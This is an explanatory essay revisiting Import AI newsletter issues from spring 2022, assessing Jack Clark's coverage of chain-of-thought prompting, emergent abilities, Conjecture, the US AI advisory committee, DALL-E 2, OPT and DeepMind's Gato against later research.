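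One test question is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the model was first shown a sample question with only its answer, it replied 27. When the sample included the working, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. With eight samples that included working, PaLM solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on 7,500 of these problems and combined with a calculator and a program for checking answers. Children aged nine to twelve average 60%.

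Clark recognized that this result was important and called it surprising, but his illustration has the steps in the wrong order. Someone asks how many apples a door can eat, and the model answers zero, then adds that doors do not eat things. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the answer cannot improve it. Wei, Wang and colleagues tested putting the explanation after the answer and found it no better than ordinary prompting. To check whether the extra computation alone helped, they also had the model write a row of dots before answering, and that made almost no difference.

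Clark headed the paragraph "Chain-of-thought = reasoning". This had some support, because the written steps were sound in 48 of 50 correct answers from LaMDA, another Google model. The paper left open whether those steps match the computation inside the model.

### Are the jumps real?

Clark's other major claim was that scaling produces "discontinuous capability jumps", the sudden appearance of abilities that nobody had anticipated. The idea was familiar at Anthropic. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that a smoothly falling loss might hide qualitative changes, and the February paper that Clark co-wrote gave examples.

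PaLM was weaker evidence than Clark implied that abilities appear suddenly as models grow. He cited dramatic improvements in reasoning, reading comprehension and natural language inference, which is judging whether one sentence follows from another. But for the last two, Google's announcement gave comparisons with the previous best models, and beating a record by a wide margin doesn't show that an ability appeared suddenly with scale. In the same item, Clark quoted Google as saying that the average BIG-bench score rose steadily, although an average can do so while scores on single tasks jump. Chain-of-thought prompting was better evidence. In tests by Wei, Wang and colleagues, it helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent nonsense and often did worse with it than without it.

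That June, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the phenomenon its usual definition, that an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring. They argued that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025), while smoother metrics show gradual progress. The scoring may partly explain GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition.

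Their explanation holds in some cases but not in others. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a test on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. The researchers scored models at many points during training by accuracy, the probability they gave to the right choice, and a smooth measure of error. All three measures began to improve only when the loss fell below a certain level.

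Chance can also produce an apparent jump. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models repeatedly from different random starting points and tested whether they could add longer numbers than they had trained on. The results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure. A graph with one model per size could therefore show a jump because one run landed in the better cluster. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It is still unclear how many of the rest reflect a real change in a model's internal workings.

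So "unanticipated" has held up better than "discontinuous". Clark's emphasis on model size has held up less well. If an ability depends on the loss, a small model can gain the ability by training on enough data, as Chinchilla's scores already suggested. Models with a few billion parameters now write useful chains of thought, which in 2022 seemed to require a hundred billion.

### Conjecture and the pace of progress

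Issue 291 also covers Conjecture, a new London company working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Conjecture (2022) announced itself on 8 April as a for-profit company founded by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, the volunteer group behind GPT-NeoX-20B. The backers included Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed that November.

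Clark took Conjecture's launch as a sign of fast progress, because he expected a burst of work on both capabilities and safety at the start of a take-off. Conjecture is an example only of the safety work, since its founders wrote in *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* that they did not intend to "push the capabilities frontier". They had also started the company in late 2021, so it can't have been a response to Chinchilla or PaLM. Clark's other reason was that the rest of the issue made it feel like a time of rapid progress. This was the better argument, since the item just before covered PaLM.

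In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published a more direct measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It is the company's record of pretraining loss, the loss of its models after they have learned to predict text and before any further training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast.

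Under a plain power law, improvement would slow, because each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. The acceleration therefore suggests better methods, much faster growth in compute, or both. The evidence covers only one company, one kind of text and less than a year of models. But Clark wrote in 2022 that nobody knew where the limits of scale lay, and OpenAI has evidently not reached them.

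By this measure, progress was slow in the years just after Clark's item, but much of what changed in those years does not show up in loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer.

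## Late April and May: the advisory committee, DALL-E 2 and Gato

Over the winter, Clark had argued that governments were losing ground to companies. On 25 April, in *Import AI 292*, he told readers that he was joining the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) part-time. The committee advises the US President and the National AI Initiative Office, the White House office that coordinates federal work on AI. He would keep his job at Anthropic and go to Washington for the first meeting on 4 May.

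### How Clark got the seat

The U.S. Department of Commerce appointed Clark and 26 others from among people nominated by the public, though Clark wrote that he had been "elected". According to NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023), the department received 487 nominations, and the Secretary of Commerce chose the members. Members serve three-year terms without pay. They disclose their finances, certify that they are not registered lobbyists, and must stay out of any matter in which they or their employer has a financial interest, unless an exception or a waiver applies.

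Congress listed thirteen subjects for the committee to advise on, including American competitiveness, the workforce and progress toward artificial general intelligence, but gave it no power to make rules or fund programmes. Its members included academics, a trade unionist and the heads of several non-profits. The vice chair came from Google, and other members came from Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. Clark, who was also a member, had worried about some of these companies' control of computing.

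### What the committee recommended

NAIAC's first annual report has 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions. Clark sat on two of the five working groups, research and competitiveness. Two of the research objectives resemble things he had already worked on. One is a national research resource, much like the research cloud that Clark and his Anthropic colleagues had requested in February 2022. A federal task force had already drawn up the plan for this resource, and the committee endorsed it. The other is an "observatory" to measure AI progress around the world, which is close to what the AI Index does. NAIAC presented the report as the consensus of all its members, so it is impossible to say how much of either idea came from Clark.

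President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists the committee's proposals beside the matching parts of the order. Some match closely: the committee had asked for a senior AI official in each agency, a council to coordinate technology policy and progress on the research resource, and the order provided for chief AI officers, a White House AI council and a pilot of the resource. Other matches are loose. The committee had proposed a university to train civil servants in digital skills, while the matching passage only directs officials to identify where they need AI talent and to speed up hiring. Even the close matches are weak evidence that the committee influenced the order, since many people were asking for the same things and the order credits the task force for the research pilot.

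The committee's work on safety came closest to Anthropic's own concerns. NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), a two-sentence statement, warned that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks". NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), published the same month, summarized a public hearing. It included experts' suggestions for licensing certain AI systems and requiring "kill switches", and noted that experts disagreed about whether the long-term risks were existential.

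NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024) advised the new US AI Safety Institute to study bias and social harms as well as the dangers of advanced models. It described the evidence for catastrophic risks as "for now, largely speculative", and cited a finding that 86% of evaluations of generative AI assessed only what a system can do, not how people use it or how it affects society. Clark was still a member of the committee that month, but was not among the six members it named as contributors. None of these documents shows what he thought of them.

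When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order, though his administration kept the chief AI officers and the research pilot. On 28 January the committee voted for a draft report listing ten priorities for the new administration (Akin Gump, *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues*, 2025). The first members' terms were due to end that spring unless the Secretary renewed them.

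The committee still exists but shows little sign of activity. NIST, the standards agency that runs it, updated the committee's web page, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, in July 2026. The page lists no upcoming meetings, invites nominations, and tells readers to write in for the members' names.

### DALL-E 2

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022, the day after issue 290 came out. It makes a picture from a written description, in three stages:

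1. CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model, turns the description into an **embedding**, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. OpenAI had trained CLIP on 400 million images with captions, so that an image and its own caption get similar embeddings and mismatched pairs get different ones.
2. A second model, the **prior**, takes the description and its embedding and produces an embedding of the kind that CLIP would give to a fitting image.
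3. A **diffusion decoder** turns the image embedding into a picture. During training, OpenAI added random noise to real images and taught the decoder to remove it. To make a new picture, the decoder starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the embedding. Two more models then enlarge the result from 64 pixels across to 1,024.

A caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits countless images, so the prior is needed to narrow the choice to one kind. The embedding still leaves out small details, so the decoder can produce many variations with the same subject and style. In OpenAI's tests, people found the pictures more varied than those of GLIDE, the company's previous generator, in about 70% of comparisons, but were almost evenly split on which looked more realistic.

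OpenAI first gave about 400 people access to DALL-E 2, roughly half of them its own employees. It had removed violent and sexual images from the training data. In July it began inviting a million people from a waiting list and charging for images beyond a free allowance.

Issues 291 to 295 of Import AI have no item on DALL-E 2. Sebastian Ruder, a language processing researcher who also wrote a newsletter, put it first among the new models in *PaLM, DALL-E 2, Chinchilla, Chain-of-thought prompting, Values and Culture in NLP*, an edition he called "somewhat delayed". He explained the prior and the decoder, complained that OpenAI had said little about the training data, and suggested that a model trained on captions might be poor at tasks such as counting.

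Clark did cover a closely related weakness in issue 292, which describes Winoground, a test in which a model has to match two images to two captions that contain the same words in a different order. People scored close to 90%. The models, which included CLIP, typically scored around 30% at choosing the caption and 15% or less at choosing the image. Guessing would give 25%. OpenAI's paper on DALL-E 2, which depends on CLIP, showed the system confusing which of two cubes should be red and which blue.

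Clark names DALL-E 2 once in those five issues, at the end of issue 292, as one of the inspirations for his story "Silicon Stories". In the story, set in 2028, a father makes up bedtime stories while an AI system projects matching pictures. When his daughter asks for the Earth fighting the Sun, the projected Earth grows arms. Parents and children spend more time together, but some families later lose their electricity and internet through poverty or disaster. Their children have come to depend on "imaginations in a box" and now have none. Clark focuses more on who has reliable access to the system than on the quality of its pictures.

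### The reply to an artist

Clark first discussed DALL-E 2 directly that summer, in issue 298, after OpenAI had begun to charge for it. The artist and game developer David OReilly had called it a scam because OpenAI was selling the product of "a century of human effort" by other people. Clark compared this criticism to early objections to collage and music sampling. He thought people were nervous because such models cost so much to build that they were bound to become products. He wrote that the reaction would be "radically different" if DALL-E 2 were a free public service, and that many criticisms of AI were really criticisms of "technology under capitalism".

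The comparison with sampling supports OReilly, whose complaint was about payment, more than it supports Clark. Starting in 1991, American courts ruled that musicians needed permission to sample a recording, and record companies now routinely pay for it.

The claim about a free service was soon partly tested. In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run at no charge. Artists sued the company the following January over the use of their work without consent or payment. Making the model free clearly did not satisfy them, although this was not quite the public service Clark had in mind, because Stability AI was a business.

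### OPT and the leak that came later

In issue 294, Clark covered OPT, a family of language models Facebook had built to resemble GPT-3. The company had released the weights of a 30-billion-parameter version and planned to release more. Clark saw this as a direct reaction to companies that sold access to their models but kept the weights private. Facebook's paper supports his view, since it argues that outsiders can't properly study a model available only through a paid interface. Anthropic also kept its models private, including those in the February paper, which Clark linked to in the item.

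Clark called sharing the weights "a big deal" for research, but his teaser mocked Facebook for liking to "fling stuff onto the internet", and he worried that someone would put the weights on a file-sharing site. He had the terms slightly wrong. Researchers had to apply for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, but anyone could download the smaller ones. His worry was still reasonable. In February 2023 Facebook's parent company offered LLaMA, a stronger model, to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights as a torrent.

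He was most enthusiastic about the logbook Facebook published with OPT. It records two months of training on 992 chips, with at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures. In March he had argued that companies kept this kind of practical knowledge to themselves, and now Facebook, one of the largest, had published some of it.

### Gato: one sequence for everything

On 12 May, DeepMind published Gato, a single neural network that can play video games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm. Clark covered it in *Import AI 295* on 20 May as "the dawn of really preliminary, general AI systems".

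Gato is built like a language model, and DeepMind's main task was to turn every kind of data into one sequence of tokens:

1. Text is split into pieces of words from a vocabulary of 32,000, and each piece has a number from 0 to 31,999.
2. Images are cut into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order. A small network turns each square into a vector that takes up one place in the sequence.
3. Button presses are already separate choices, so each one becomes a whole number below 1,024.
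4. Joint torques, the turning forces in a robot's joints, vary continuously between −1 and 1. DeepMind divided this range into 1,024 equal steps and numbered them from 32,000 to 33,023. A torque of 0.3 falls in step 665, counting from zero, and becomes token 32,665.

For each moment of a game or robot task, the sequence contains what the agent observes, then a separator, then the action it takes. Gato learns to predict text and actions, but not images or sensor readings. After training, it reads an observation and produces the action one token at a time. Ordinary software converts the tokens back into a button press or a set of torques, and the next observation joins the end of the sequence.

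Clark wrote that DeepMind had done for reinforcement learning what GPT-3 did for text. This is misleading, because Gato learned by imitating recordings, not from rewards. Most of the recordings came from specialist agents that DeepMind had trained separately with reinforcement learning.

The largest version of Gato has 1.18 billion parameters. DeepMind kept it small so that it could respond quickly enough to control a real robot. It can take in 1,024 tokens at a time, half as many as GPT-3, and Clark was surprised that this was enough. In a game with images of 80 by 64 pixels, each step takes 22 tokens, with 20 for the image and one each for a separator and a button press. The 1,024 tokens therefore cover about 46 steps, or roughly three seconds at 15 steps a second. DeepMind treated this as a limitation because a demonstration of a new task was too long to fit in the prompt.

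DeepMind scored Gato on a scale from 0% for random behaviour to 100% for expert performance on each task. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 of 51 Atari games. Its conversation was often shallow or wrong, and Clark's summary that Gato could "do okay" was fair.

### The "Bitter Lesson" and the question of transfer

Clark called Gato "another nice example" of the Bitter Lesson. In a 2019 essay of that name, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. In Clark's version, "the dumb things" tend to work really well, given enough scale.

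Gato's method was certainly simple, and in DeepMind's tests larger versions did better. But it is an odd example of scale. Its training covered about 524 billion tokens, so the usual estimate gives

6 × (1.18 × 10⁹) × (524 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.7 × 10²¹ operations,

or about one eighty-fifth of GPT-3's training compute. This leaves out the training of the specialists Gato imitated, without which it would have had little to learn from. Gato shows that one simple network can absorb the skills of many specialists, but not that it could have acquired those skills without them.

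Critics also objected that Gato showed little transfer, meaning that training on one task did little to improve its performance on others. The headline scores don't show whether this is true, because Gato had trained on all 604 tasks. But DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on Atari alone, and this specialist beat the human average in 44 games, while Gato did so in 23. At that size, sharing a network with hundreds of other tasks seems to have hurt Gato more than it helped.

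DeepMind also left four tasks out of Gato's training, then trained it on some examples of each. The earlier training helped with three of them but not with the fourth, an Atari boxing game that looks unlike the rest of the data. Gato therefore transferred some of what it had learned, but much less than a person does when picking up a new video game after playing others. Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's senior researchers, nevertheless declared on Twitter that "the game is over" and that the rest was a matter of scale, but Clark's assessment, "very preliminary", was more accurate.

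Later systems transferred more to new situations when they started from a model that had already learned a lot. In 2023 Google DeepMind took a large model trained on web text and images and trained it to output robot actions as tokens, much as Gato did. The resulting system, RT-2, succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, against 32% for its predecessor, which lacked the web training. In 2024 the company's SIMA, which follows plain-language instructions in 3D video games, did better after training on nine games than versions trained on one game each.

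In 2026 the most capable general agents are large language models. They write and run code, search the web and operate a computer's mouse and keyboard, and they can work on a task for hours. Many robots run on models adapted from similar base models. Gato's central idea of treating actions as tokens has therefore lasted, but developers no longer pursue general ability by training a small network from scratch on recordings of specialists.

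### Did Clark write more about policy?

The appointment did not make the newsletter more political that spring. Clark had published his longest arguments about computing and political power before it, between January and early April. Issues 293 to 295 contained no item on a law or a government plan. The closest were his items on two Chinese datasets. One had 260 million images of faces, and Clark remarked that surveillance is "a fundamental input to any political system". The other contained photographs of licence plates from roadside cameras, and he noted that Chinese universities could obtain such data.

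The Gato item would have been a natural place for more discussion of policy. Clark had once used the "Why this matters" section to connect a new supercomputer to the decline of the state, but for Gato the section contains only a quotation from DeepMind saying that researchers and the public should consider the risks and benefits of such models. Three issues are too few to establish a trend, and Clark wrote about policy again in July. In issue 297 he announced a $71,000 competition for tools to audit AI systems, which he had helped to organise, and in issue 298 he went through the British government's plans for light regulation principle by principle.
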